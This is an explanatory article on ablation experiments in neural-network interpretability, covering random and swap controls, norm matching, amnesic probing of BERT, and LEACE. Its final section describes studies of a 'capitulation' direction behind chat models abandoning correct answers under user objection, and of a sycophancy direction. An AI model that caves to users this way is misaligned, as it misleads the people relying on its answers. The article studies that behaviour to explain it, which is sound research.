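# Deleting directions inside neural networks, and what random controls and swaps add to the evidence

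## Three ways to intervene on a direction

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers record the numbers that pass between a trained network's layers and try to work out which of them carry which information. In one standard experiment, called deletion or, in most papers, ablation, they remove one part of the network's internal state while the network runs and see what it can no longer do. If a language model can no longer tell friendly film reviews from hostile ones after the deletion, it seems to have been using the deleted part to distinguish them.

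Even if deleting a direction makes a network fail, that direction may not represent friendliness. Any large enough disturbance breaks a network, so the failure might only show that the deletion was large. A network can also depend heavily on a direction that has little to do with friendliness. Researchers therefore compare deletion with two other interventions. One adds a random change of the same size. The other replaces the direction's value with the value it has on a different input, and checks whether the output changes to match.

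### Activations and learned directions

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a list of d numbers, called the activation, for each token position. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, d is 896; in many models with seven or eight billion parameters, it is 4,096.

Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Neither overwrites the activation. Each computes a new vector and adds it to what is already there, so that, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, the activation after layer ℓ is a running sum:

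h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 encodes the input token, and each other term is one module's contribution. This running sum is called the residual stream. Information from an early layer stays available to all later layers unless some module cancels it. Editing the stream at one layer changes the input to every later module.

An activation h is a list of d numbers, which can also be seen as an arrow in d-dimensional space with length ‖h‖. A direction is a unit vector v in that space, and the dot product h·v gives the activation's component along it. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions and that the component measures how strongly a concept is present. Researchers turned to directions partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The hypothesis remains unproven, as Barez and colleagues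 note, and its weaker form covers only some concepts.

There are two common ways to learn a direction from data. The first, the difference of means, subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive examples and scales the result to length 1. The second trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activation. A logistic-regression probe with weights w assigns an activation h the probability 1/(1 + exp(−w·h)), and the direction is w/‖w‖. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to template film reviews in the small model GPT-2. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.991, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A random direction had a similarity of 0.005 with each.

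An accurate probe shows that information is present in a model's activations. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, learned eight emotion directions in Qwen2.5-0.5B and found that a classifier given only the components along those directions could sort positive from negative tweets with 88.66% accuracy. That result measures what a separate classifier can extract, and the model itself might ignore all of it. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing the activation. Amnesic probing, for example, deletes what a probe can recover and then measures the model's behaviour again.

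### Deletion, random addition and swap

Deleting a direction means subtracting the activation's component along it:

h' = h − (h·v)v

Since v has length 1, the new component h'·v is exactly zero, while everything perpendicular to v stays as it was. Mean deletion puts back the average m of h·v over some dataset:

h' = h − (h·v)v + mv

Either way, the component no longer varies from input to input. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) states this general principle and warns that the choice of fixed value can matter a great deal. In its image classifiers, setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*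 (2023) attributes to Chan and colleagues the objection that both zeros and averages push the network too far from activations it could actually produce.

An extreme case shows why the choice between mean deletion and zero deletion matters. Suppose the component along v equals 20 on every input, so it carries no information about the input. Mean deletion leaves the activation unchanged, but zero deletion removes 20 units that later layers may rely on as a constant offset, and the model's performance may collapse. If that happened, a researcher who ran only zero deletion would report that the direction is crucial and might look for the concept it represents.

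Researchers must also choose whether to delete the direction at one layer, at selected token positions, or across the whole network. If they edit only one layer, later modules can write the component back. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes the whole-network version, which projects the direction out at three points in every layer so that no module can write to it.

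The random control adds a vector r whose length equals that of the deleted part:

h' = h + r, with ‖r‖ = |h·v|

To get r, one draws d independent numbers from a normal distribution and rescales the list to the required length. In high dimensions, such a vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance, with a typical cosine of about 1/√d. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies the direction behind a model declining to answer, reports cosines of 0 ± 0.02 between random directions and the learned one in Qwen3-4B, which matches 1/√d for d around 2,500. The random vector therefore changes the activation by the chosen amount but barely changes its component along v.

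For a swap, the researcher runs the network on a second input, records its activation h* at the same layer and position, and installs that component in the first run:

h' = h − (h·v)v + (h*·v)v

The choice of second input determines which piece of information changes. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the activations for the prompt "The Colosseum is in" encode that the text is English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Deleting any of these can spoil the answer "Rome". Activations from "The Louvre is in" differ almost only in the landmark, so if swapping them in changes the answer to "Paris", the edited part deals with the landmark.

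If a direction matters, deleting it should make the model fail at something, and swapping it should change the output in a specific, predictable way. Tigges and colleagues tried both on sentiment. In Pythia-2.8b, they deleted the sentiment direction at every token and every layer, which cut accuracy to 62% on reviews the model had classified perfectly, where chance is 50%. Deleting a small set of random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. In the smaller Pythia-1.4b, they swapped the sentiment component between paired phrases at a single layer. This flipped the model's verdict in 53.5% of cases, against 0.6% for a random direction. They had optimised that sentiment direction to make swaps succeed on a toy dataset, and a plain difference of means flipped only 17.4%.

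### How large each change is

The under-1% figure for random directions sounds like a decisive control. Some arithmetic shows why it is much weaker than it looks.

If an activation of 4,096 numbers has length 100 and its component along the learned direction v is 20, deleting v changes the activation by 20. The squared lengths of perpendicular parts add, so the deletion removes 400 of the activation's squared length of 10,000, or 4%.

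Deleting one random direction instead changes the activation much less. The squared length of 10,000 is spread over 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction accounts for about 10,000/4,096 ≈ 2.4 of it on average. The typical change is the square root, 100/64 ≈ 1.6. Deleting the original direction moves the activation about thirteen times as far. Removing 4% of the squared length with random directions would require deleting about 164 of them, or 4% of all the dimensions.

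Adding a random vector of length 20 changes the activation by the same amount as deletion, but it has a different effect on the activation's length. Deletion shortens the activation from 100 to √(10,000 − 400) ≈ 98, while adding a random vector perpendicular to it lengthens it to √(10,000 + 400) ≈ 102. (Real random vectors are only nearly perpendicular, which changes the resulting length by about 0.3 either way.) The size of a swap depends on the second input. If that input's component along the direction is −20, the swap moves the activation by 40 and leaves its length at 100.

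| Intervention | Change to the activation | Length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delete v | 20 | 98 |
| Delete one random direction | about 1.6 | just under 100 |
| Delete 164 random directions | about 20 | about 98 |
| Add a random vector of length 20 | 20 | about 102 |
| Swap in a component of −20 | 40 | 100 |

A rank-matched control deletes the same number of random directions as the original intervention, while a size-matched control changes the activation by the same length. Tigges and colleagues deleted a small set of random directions, which removes little of the activation, so their comparison cannot separate what the sentiment direction carries from how much of the activation it takes up.

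Khan and colleagues measured the difference using eight emotion directions, which span seven dimensions because the eight contrasts sum to zero. Deleting those seven dimensions from Qwen2.5-0.5B removed 4.66% of the activation's squared length. Deleting seven random dimensions removed 0.77%, almost exactly the expected 7/896 (0.78%). In the 3B model, the figures were 8.10% and 0.35%, a ratio of more than twenty.

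In the rank-matched comparison on tweets, deleting the emotion dimensions lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 9.33 percentage points, compared with 0.78 points for the random dimensions. Khan and colleagues then scaled each emotion deletion down, removing only a fraction β of the component, until its size matched the random deletion. The extra loss from deleting emotion dimensions rather than random ones fell from 8.55 points to 2.39. Part of that fall comes from deleting less. A researcher could instead leave the emotion deletion at full strength and enlarge the random change, but the two procedures may give different results because damage doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the size of the change.

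Unequal deletion sizes can reverse a conclusion. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) examines sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of learned directions with only a few active at a time. The median deletion had length 3.60 among the most rarely active tenth of directions and 14.76 among the most frequently active tenth. Deleting the rare directions had about 0.68 times the raw effect of deleting a random counterpart, but about 1.69 times the effect per unit of length. Both calculations used the same deletions, and both results were statistically significant at the usual threshold.

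### Necessity, sufficiency and represented content

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour fail, on the inputs tested and with the rest of the network free to change in response. A component is sufficient if installing its value produces the behaviour that goes with that value, in the setting tested. Current papers use the words this way. For example, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) treats adding a direction as the test of sufficiency and deleting it as the test of necessity.

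Barez and colleagues give the stricter textbook definition of sufficiency, under which a component is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. But the test they describe patches the component into a run that lacks the relevant information and leaves the rest of the network active. A positive result therefore shows only that the component is sufficient given the rest of the network.

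A component's represented content is what it stands for, which is different from how much the output depends on it. The constant component of 20 had no content that varied with the input, but the output may have depended on it heavily. A component can also track the plural perfectly without any later layer using it.

A direction can also be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it, as a toy network shows. Let x be 1 if the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 if it is singular. The network writes x along two perpendicular directions, u and w, so that h = xu + xw. The output is the larger of h·u and h·w, where 1 means a plural verb. This is an OR gate, which Heimersheim and Nanda use to show how different interventions reveal different parts of a circuit.

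| Intervention | Output, singular subject | Output, plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Delete u | 0 | 1 |
| Delete w | 0 | 1 |
| Delete both | 0 | 0 |
| Swap in the plural value along u | 1 | 1 |
| Swap in the singular value along u | 0 | 1 |

Deleting either copy alone doesn't change the output on any input, even though the output computation uses both. Installing the plural value along u by itself produces a plural verb, so each copy is sufficient for the plural but neither is necessary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, makes the same point about redundant components in general. In the last two rows, swapping the value along u from singular to plural changes the output, but swapping it from plural to singular does not, because the untouched copy along w keeps the output at 1. A researcher who tried only the second swap would therefore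 miss u.

The toy network's second copy already existed before the deletion, and nothing in the network reacts to the deletion. Real networks also show self-repair, in which later components change their output after a deletion and offset part of the damage.

Redundancy poses little threat to a typical experiment if both copies sit in the same activation. The difference of means between plural and singular sentences points halfway between u and w, and deleting that one direction removes both copies. But a researcher can miss a copy in another layer or at another token. Tigges and colleagues found such copies when they gave Pythia-2.8b short stories about who loves and who hates parties. The model stored sentiment at the commas as well as in the phrases before them. With attention patterns held fixed, swapping the phrases alone reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, swapping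 the commas alone by 37%, and swapping everything by 75%. The two separate effects add up almost exactly to the combined effect, so changing either store alone reveals its share. If the model had combined the stores like an OR gate, either one would have been enough, and changing just one would have shown no effect.

Experiments on deleted directions address two questions, whether deleting the direction has more effect than a comparable disturbance and what the direction stands for. Evidence on the first can be strong while the second stays open. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports an example from GPT-2 small, in which five attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention module) were deleted. This hurt performance on a copying task far more than deleting random heads or heads from the same layers, on data not used to select the five heads (p =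 0.001 for each comparison). The researchers also tested whether the deletion hurt copying more than an unrelated arithmetic task, by a wider margin than deleting random heads would. The evidence for this was weak at first (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

The same gap appears when directions are added. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), learned directions clearly shifted behaviour, while three kinds of control, including random vectors of equal length, did almost nothing. The study concludes that the effect is specific to the learned direction, but does not claim that this direction is the model's unique representation of the behaviour. That caution seems right, because many directions that overlap with the true one would pass the same test.

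Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues in *What Would Falsify It?* that when an intervention fails to beat its control, the effect is only "not established" for that site, that strength and that measure of the output. In the toy network, deleting u would have exactly zero effect, but it would be wrong to infer that the output doesn't depend on u.

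## Deleting grammatical information from BERT

The random control is older than the sentiment and emotion studies. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) included it in a test of whether BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, uses grammar to predict them. Earlier studies had shown only that probes could read parts of speech and sentence structure from BERT's activations with high accuracy. Later work on erasing concepts copied the paper's design.

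They tested six properties of each word. The dependency label gives the word's relation to the word it attaches to, such as subject or object (41 labels). Two more properties are the word's part of speech in a fine-grained scheme (45 tags) and in a coarse one (12 tags, such as noun or verb). The named-entity label marks people, places and other named things (19 labels). The last two are whether a phrase starts at the word and whether one ends there.

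The main experiment edited the activation that leaves BERT's last layer. Only the output layer, which turns the activation into a word, receives the edited version, so no later layer could compensate for the edit.

### Iterative nullspace projection

To delete a property, they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed to remove gender and race from text representations. It works as follows:

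1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations. With k labels, its weights form a matrix W with k rows, one direction per label.
2. Project every activation h onto the nullspace of W, which is the set of vectors for which Wh = 0. With one direction, this is the deletion formula h − (h·v)v. With several, it removes everything in the subspace they span. The classifier now gives every input the same scores.
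3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations. It usually still has some success, because many directions correlate partly with the property.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues stopped once it came within one percentage point of that.

Ravfogel and colleagues showed why one round of deletion is too few, using GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated words from female-associated ones fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. Removing ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones, such as "woman" minus "man", lowered it only to 80.7%.

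The number of deleted directions grows quickly when a property has many labels. For dependency labels, 18 rounds of 41 directions each removed 738 directions from activations that have only 768 dimensions. A deletion that large would hurt almost any model, whatever the directions stood for.

### Random directions and returned labels

Elazar and colleagues therefore added two controls. One, called Rand, deletes as many random directions as INLP did. If Rand does at least as much damage as INLP, they take the experiment as no evidence that BERT uses the property.

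The selectivity control tests whether INLP also removed information that merely correlates with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence. Elazar and colleagues appended 32 numbers encoding the true label to each edited activation, then retrained the output layer while keeping the rest of BERT fixed. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label is enough to account for the damage; otherwise, the deletion removed something else as well.

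The table gives their results with the target word included in BERT's input. In this setting, BERT predicts the word correctly about 94% of the time before any deletion. All accuracies are percentages.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy after INLP | After Rand | With labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.00 (11.44) | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
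| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50 (13.22) | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34 (31.76) | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.53 (86.09) | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.12 (59.25) | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.09 (58.51) | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that dependency labels, parts of speech and named entities all matter for word prediction. Their evidence is good for coarse part of speech, because INLP lowered word accuracy by 32 points, while deleting as many random directions lowered it by less than 5. Their evidence is much weaker for dependency labels. Deleting 738 random directions left only 30 dimensions and reduced word accuracy to 12.31%, so deleting the learned directions could not lower it much further. When the researchers hid the target word, INLP deleted 820 directions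 for dependency labels, which is more than the number of dimensions in BERT. INLP and Rand then gave the same accuracy, 4.67%, because neither left any information in the representation.

Phrase boundaries show why probe accuracy is a poor guide to what BERT uses. Probes detected them well above chance, yet deleting them slightly raised BERT's accuracy at predicting words, so its output layer apparently doesn't use them. This applies only to the last layer, since deleting phrase boundaries from the middle layers made predictions somewhat worse when the target word was hidden.

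Full recovery would mean an accuracy of about 97 or 98%, rather than the original 94%, because adding the labels to intact activations and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Accuracy recovers to that level for coarse part of speech, but falls about 5 points short for fine part of speech and more than 20 points short for dependency labels.

Even full recovery is limited evidence, because the control returns the labels and retrains the output layer at the same time. A part-of-speech tag only narrows a word down to a category such as plural nouns, which has thousands of members. Accuracy rose from 12.31% to 92.68%, so the retrained layer must also have used information about the word's identity in dimensions that survived the deletion, which the original output layer had not used. Retraining alone might therefore have repaired much of the damage, but Elazar and colleagues report no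 run that retrained the output layer without returning the labels.

The paper's best evidence that the deletion removed part of speech in particular is the pattern of errors. With the target word hidden, deleting coarse part of speech lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78.01% to 4.28% and on determiners (words like "the" and "a") from 82.29% to 16.64%, but on nouns only from 42.91% to 34.26%. Deleting random directions did not lower accuracy on determiners. BERT also began to predict words of the wrong class, such as "rotate" for "and" and "say" for "of". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the deletion and 3,982 times after. Such mistakes are what we would expect if the deletion removed information about word class, but this prediction is less specific than the one a swap would test.

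### When the probe learns the wrong direction

The procedure depends on the classifiers finding directions that belong to the property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that they may fail to find them, even when the property's own features alone can predict it perfectly.

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, (m, p). The model's task depends only on the sign of m, and the concept to delete is the sign of p. The probe's training examples are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −3) and (−1, 3). A boundary based on p alone classifies them perfectly, and the nearest examples are 1 away from it. But a support vector machine, the kind of linear classifier that Elazar and colleagues used, maximizes the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Weighting m and p equally puts every example √2 ≈ 1.41 away. The learned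 direction is therefore (1, 1)/√2, which contains as much of the task feature as of the concept.

Deleting that direction turns the activation (1, 3) into (−1, 1), and (1, −3) into (2, −2). Before the deletion, m was 1 in both, so the model gave both the same answer. Now m is −1 in the first and 2 in the second, and the answers differ. The model's accuracy falls, and its output now depends on p, which it didn't use before the deletion.

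Kumar and colleagues tested this on trained classifiers. They trained each classifier only on examples with the same value of the concept, so it could not learn to use the concept. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Deleting negation with INLP should not have affected accuracy, but accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data that INLP used. On two Twitter datasets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60% when INLP used correlated data. By the logic of amnesic probing, each drop would count as evidence that the classifier used the concept.

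The Rand control can't detect this error. Deleting directions that contain task features does more damage than deleting random ones, so the result would look like evidence that the model uses the concept. The selectivity control, which gives back the concept label and retrains the output layer, should catch some of these errors because the label can't restore unrelated features. But the errors arise when the concept and the task are correlated, and then the label helps the retrained layer even if the original model ignored the concept. If the concept and task labels agree on 80% of examples, an output layer that copies the concept label scores 80%, and only the remaining gap to the original accuracy would reveal the mistake.

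The worry is fairly serious for grammar, because a word's part of speech depends largely on which word it is. The features that predict "determiner" therefore overlap heavily with the ones BERT needs to produce "the".

### Deleting less with class means

Two newer methods avoid the long series of classifiers. Mean projection, from Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, takes its directions from averages. For each label i, it computes

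w_i = u_i − u_r

where u_i is the average activation of words with that label and u_r is the average of all the others. It then projects out these k directions once. With two labels, w_1 and w_2 point in opposite directions, so the method deletes a single direction, the familiar difference of means. On gender in word vectors, Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that one such projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and that it changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

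*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. The proof that equal averages are enough is short. For an activation h, a linear predictor outputs b + Wh, and the usual training losses, such as cross-entropy, are convex in that output. The average loss over a class is therefore at least as large as the loss at the class's average activation. If every class has the same average μ, the predictor's total loss is at least that of always outputting b + Wμ.

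Many edits equalise the averages. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance, among all edits that consist of a linear map plus a constant. With two labels whose averages differ by δ, its formula reduces to

h' = h − a(h)δ, with a(h) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

Here μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary. Mean projection also subtracts a multiple of δ, but computes the multiple without Σ. Including Σ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons, so the edit changes the activations less.

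With 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, Belrose and colleagues needed to remove only 17 dimensions at each layer they edited with LEACE. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left the tags partly readable. The choice of method also changed where part of speech seemed to matter. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, whereas LEACE did little before layer 8 and had its largest effect at layer 11.

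Neither method solves the problem that Kumar and colleagues raised. If a task feature correlates with the concept, the class averages also differ along that feature, and equalising the averages removes some of the feature. An eraser that left the correlation in place would break the LEACE guarantee, because a linear classifier could use the task feature to predict the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, a variant that keeps the guarantee and protects one chosen task by preserving the covariance between the activations and that task's label.

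### The experiment repeated

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran the BERT experiment with all three methods. Fokkens and Sommerauer also helped invent mean projection. The rerun covered only dependency labels and both part-of-speech schemes, because the data for the other three properties was unavailable. The finding that BERT's last layer does not use phrase boundaries is therefore still supported only by INLP.

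The table shows word accuracy with the target word visible, which is again 94.12% before any deletion. Each random column shows the accuracy after deleting as many random directions as the method to its left deletes.

| Property | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.74 | 4.67 | 79.49 | 93.98 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60 | 4.86 | 65.39 | 93.85 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
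| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 | 90.21 | 86.87 | 94.05 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

With mean projection and LEACE, all three properties pass the random control, so the original conclusion that BERT uses them still stands, but the effects are much smaller. The loss from deleting fine part of speech fell from 82 points in the original study to 29 with mean projection and 23 with LEACE, and the loss from deleting dependency labels fell from 87 points to 15 and 7. Deleting dependency labels did the most damage under INLP, but deleting fine part of speech does the most under both newer methods. Elazar and colleagues had declined to rank the properties because INLP deleted a different number of directions for each, and their caution now seems justified.

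In the rerun, INLP failed the random control for dependency labels and fine part of speech. The failure for fine part of speech contradicts the original result, in which random deletion left accuracy at 56.47%. INLP also needed more rounds in the rerun, deleting 765 directions instead of 585. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot establish a link between either property and BERT's behaviour.

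That seems right, but the failure reflects the control as much as INLP, because the control deleted the same number of directions but removed more dimensions. For dependency labels, it deleted 779 random directions from a space of 768 dimensions, which left nothing. Its accuracy of 4.67% matches what Elazar and colleagues got after erasing the whole activation. INLP's 779 learned directions overlapped, so they lowered the rank of the data (the number of dimensions it occupies) by only 629 out of 739, leaving about 110. For fine part of speech, the control left 3 dimensions and INLP left about 122.

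The newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, change the activations much less than INLP does. When dependency labels were deleted, the average cosine similarity between an activation and its edited version was 0.31 for INLP, 0.83 for mean projection and 0.92 for LEACE. However, the random controls for the newer methods delete the same number of directions but change the activations less. Deleting 41 random directions left the similarity at 0.97.

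Returning the true labels brought accuracy to between 96.58% and 96.83% for mean projection and LEACE on all three properties, but with INLP it reached only 87.06% for dependency labels and 92.23% for fine part of speech. This fits the view that INLP had destroyed more unrelated information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also report gains of up to 96 points, but these mean little because adding the labels required a change to the output layer that by itself pushed accuracy below 6%. The final accuracies are the better comparison. As in the original study, retraining may account for part of the recovery.

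The effect on function words also persisted. With both newer methods, accuracy on determiners fell by 68 points, while accuracy on verbs did not change. Some other categories look too small to interpret. The figures for conjunctions, for instance, change in steps of 20 points, which suggests that there were only a handful of examples. All the reported numbers come from single runs, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say their repeat runs gave similar results.

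### What linear removal leaves behind

The LEACE guarantee covers linear predictors judged by a convex loss. Suppose that after an erasure, one component is always 0 for nouns, while for verbs it is −1 three-quarters of the time and 3 the rest of the time. Both averages are 0, so the guarantee holds, and a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy will learn nothing from this component. But squaring the component separates nouns from verbs perfectly. If the two classes are equally common, simply calling everything below −0.5 a verb and everything else a noun is right 87.5% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a related point about AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks positive examples above negative ones. In this example, the noun scores higher in 75% of noun-verb pairs, where uninformative scores would give 50%.

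INLP left nonlinear traces of gender in the word-vector experiment. After it had reduced a linear classifier to guessing, a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. To remove such traces, *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of nonlinear classifiers to choose what to delete. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any method can remove every nonlinear trace without damaging the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They note that, in the worst case, a network could store the information in encrypted form.

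The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole, not to each group within it. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies from many professions, where gender may still be readable among the nurses even if it is unreadable across the full set.

The importance of any nonlinear traces left by a deletion depends on which part of the network uses the edited activation. BERT's output layer can make little use of them, but a deletion in the middle of the network is followed by several nonlinear layers that might. Elazar and colleagues tested this by deleting coarse part of speech at one layer and training new probes on the later ones. With the target word visible, deletions in the first seven layers lowered later probe accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, while deletions in higher layers lowered it by 17 to 46. The early deletions probably left the word's identity intact, so later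 layers could recover its part of speech. With the word hidden, later probes reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy after a deletion at the second layer, not far above the 31.76% from guessing the most common tag.

Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer to stop later layers from restoring it, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted and applied an eraser at the first layer, ran the edited activations through the next layer, and fitted the next eraser to the result. INLP is too destructive for this, because repeating it across layers turns the output into gibberish. In the language model LLaMA-7B, scrubbing raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random dimensions left it at 0.69. An older eraser that also equalises the class averages, but disturbs the activations more, raised it to 3.24. The apparent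 importance of part of speech therefore varied by a factor of about 2.5 between methods that remove the same linear information.

The results for the larger Pythia models are harder to interpret. Scrubbing raised the error of Pythia-12B from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte, while guessing from word frequencies alone, without context, would give an error of 2.66. A model that had lost only its knowledge of parts of speech should do at least that well. Some of the damage must therefore come from the disturbance itself, and a random control that barely changes the activations cannot show how much.

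## Deleting directions tied to conversational behaviour

The BERT experiments scored one predicted word at a time. Two studies from 2026 delete a learned direction while a chat model writes a whole reply. The model runs once for every token, so the deletion has to hold across many runs. One study tests whether the model still asks what the user meant, and the other tests whether it still abandons a correct answer when the user objects.

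### Why the deletion covers every layer and position

If a researcher deletes v only at layer 40 of an 80-layer model, the component h·v is zero at that layer. But if the MLP at layer 41 adds 5v, later layers receive a component of 5, and the model may behave almost as it would without the deletion. Deleting v at a single token position can fail in the same way, because attention modules can copy the component from positions that still have it. Each new token also has its own activations, and v must be deleted from those too.

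The remedy is to repeat the deletion after every write. Let P stand for the deletion, so that Ph = h − (h·v)v. Since P is linear, deleting v from the running sum is the same as deleting it from each term:

Ph_ℓ = Ph_0 + P(Attn_1) + P(MLP_1) + … + P(Attn_ℓ) + P(MLP_ℓ)

Each module still contributes its output, minus the part along v, though that output may also change because the module now reads edited activations. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* deletes the direction three times per layer, at the layer's input, after attention has added its output, and after the MLP has added its own. Without the middle deletion, the MLP could read what attention in the same layer had just written along the direction. Both studies take all-layer deletion from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues' 2024 work on the direction behind refusals.

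Removing v from every layer makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers learn v at one layer, and the same direction may carry quite different information at layer 5. Later layers can also still write the same information along another direction.

### Asking for clarification instead of answering

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali compared how six chat models respond to requests that are in tension with their training. One set of 100 requests involved mild conflicts of values, each with a plain version and a version with added pressure. For example, one plain request was to comfort a friend whose father had just died, and the pressured version added an instruction to be excessively cheerful.

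The six models also served as judges and sorted the replies into six response modes: full compliance, compliance while disavowing the content, partial compliance, refusal with an alternative, flat refusal, and "derail". Derails are mostly requests for clarification, but the label also covers off-task replies. On the plain versions, Llama-3.3-70B derailed 42 times, complied fully 57 times, and complied with a disavowal once. It was also the only model whose published weights matched the version tested, so the deletion experiment used it to study what separates a derail from any other reply.

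The learned direction is a difference of means, taken at layer 40 from the last token before the reply begins. Jalal-Kamali learned one direction from 50 of the requests and tested it on the other 50, then exchanged the halves, so that each request was used to test only the direction learned without it. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82.

The experiment ran each test request under three conditions: no intervention, deletion of the learned direction at all 80 layers, and deletion of a random unit direction. The model always output its most probable next token, so sampling could not cause differences between the conditions.

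| Arm | Derails, first half | Derails, second half | Replies with changed wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 | – |
| Learned direction deleted | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Random direction deleted | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 42 and 44 |

Every arm received the same requests, so Jalal-Kamali compared the arms with McNemar's exact test. The test uses only the requests whose label changed and gives the probability that fair coin flips would split them at least as unevenly. In the first half, deleting the learned direction changed 14 replies from derail to another label and 2 the other way, so p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120)/2¹⁶ ≈ 0.004. In the second half, it changed 18 replies from derail to another label and none the other way (p = 0.0000076). Deleting the random direction changed four labels in the first half and none in the second.

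The labels deserve some caution because the judges agreed less on the plain versions of these requests, which the deletion experiment used. Kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, was 0.533 on those and 0.893 on the pressured versions. Still, 48 of 50 unedited replies got the same label as Llama's replies to the same requests in the original comparison, so random labelling errors probably can't explain the fall from 44 derails to 14.

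### What "equal norm" leaves unmatched

Jalal-Kamali describes the control as a random direction "of equal norm", meaning that both directions are unit vectors. This is a rank-matched control, like the random deletions in the BERT experiments, so the two deletions may cause changes of different sizes.

The study gives enough numbers to estimate how much deleting a random direction changes an activation. Llama's activations have 8,192 dimensions and a median length of 12.1 at layer 40, so the typical change there is 12.1/√8,192 ≈ 0.13. Jalal-Kamali does not report the change from deleting the learned direction. If that direction held 2% of the activation's squared length, deleting it would change the activation by 1.7, about thirteen times as much.

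A gap like that would be normal. The emotion directions in Qwen2.5 showed one, and *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) also found that a learned direction captured at least six times as much of the variance as random directions did on average.

When a researcher adds directions instead of deleting them, directions with equal norms change the activation by equal amounts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) adds a sycophancy direction and random unit vectors at the same strength, so each shifts the activation by the same distance. To match the size of the change when deleting, a researcher has to choose random directions that remove as much as the learned one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in some of their tests in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*.

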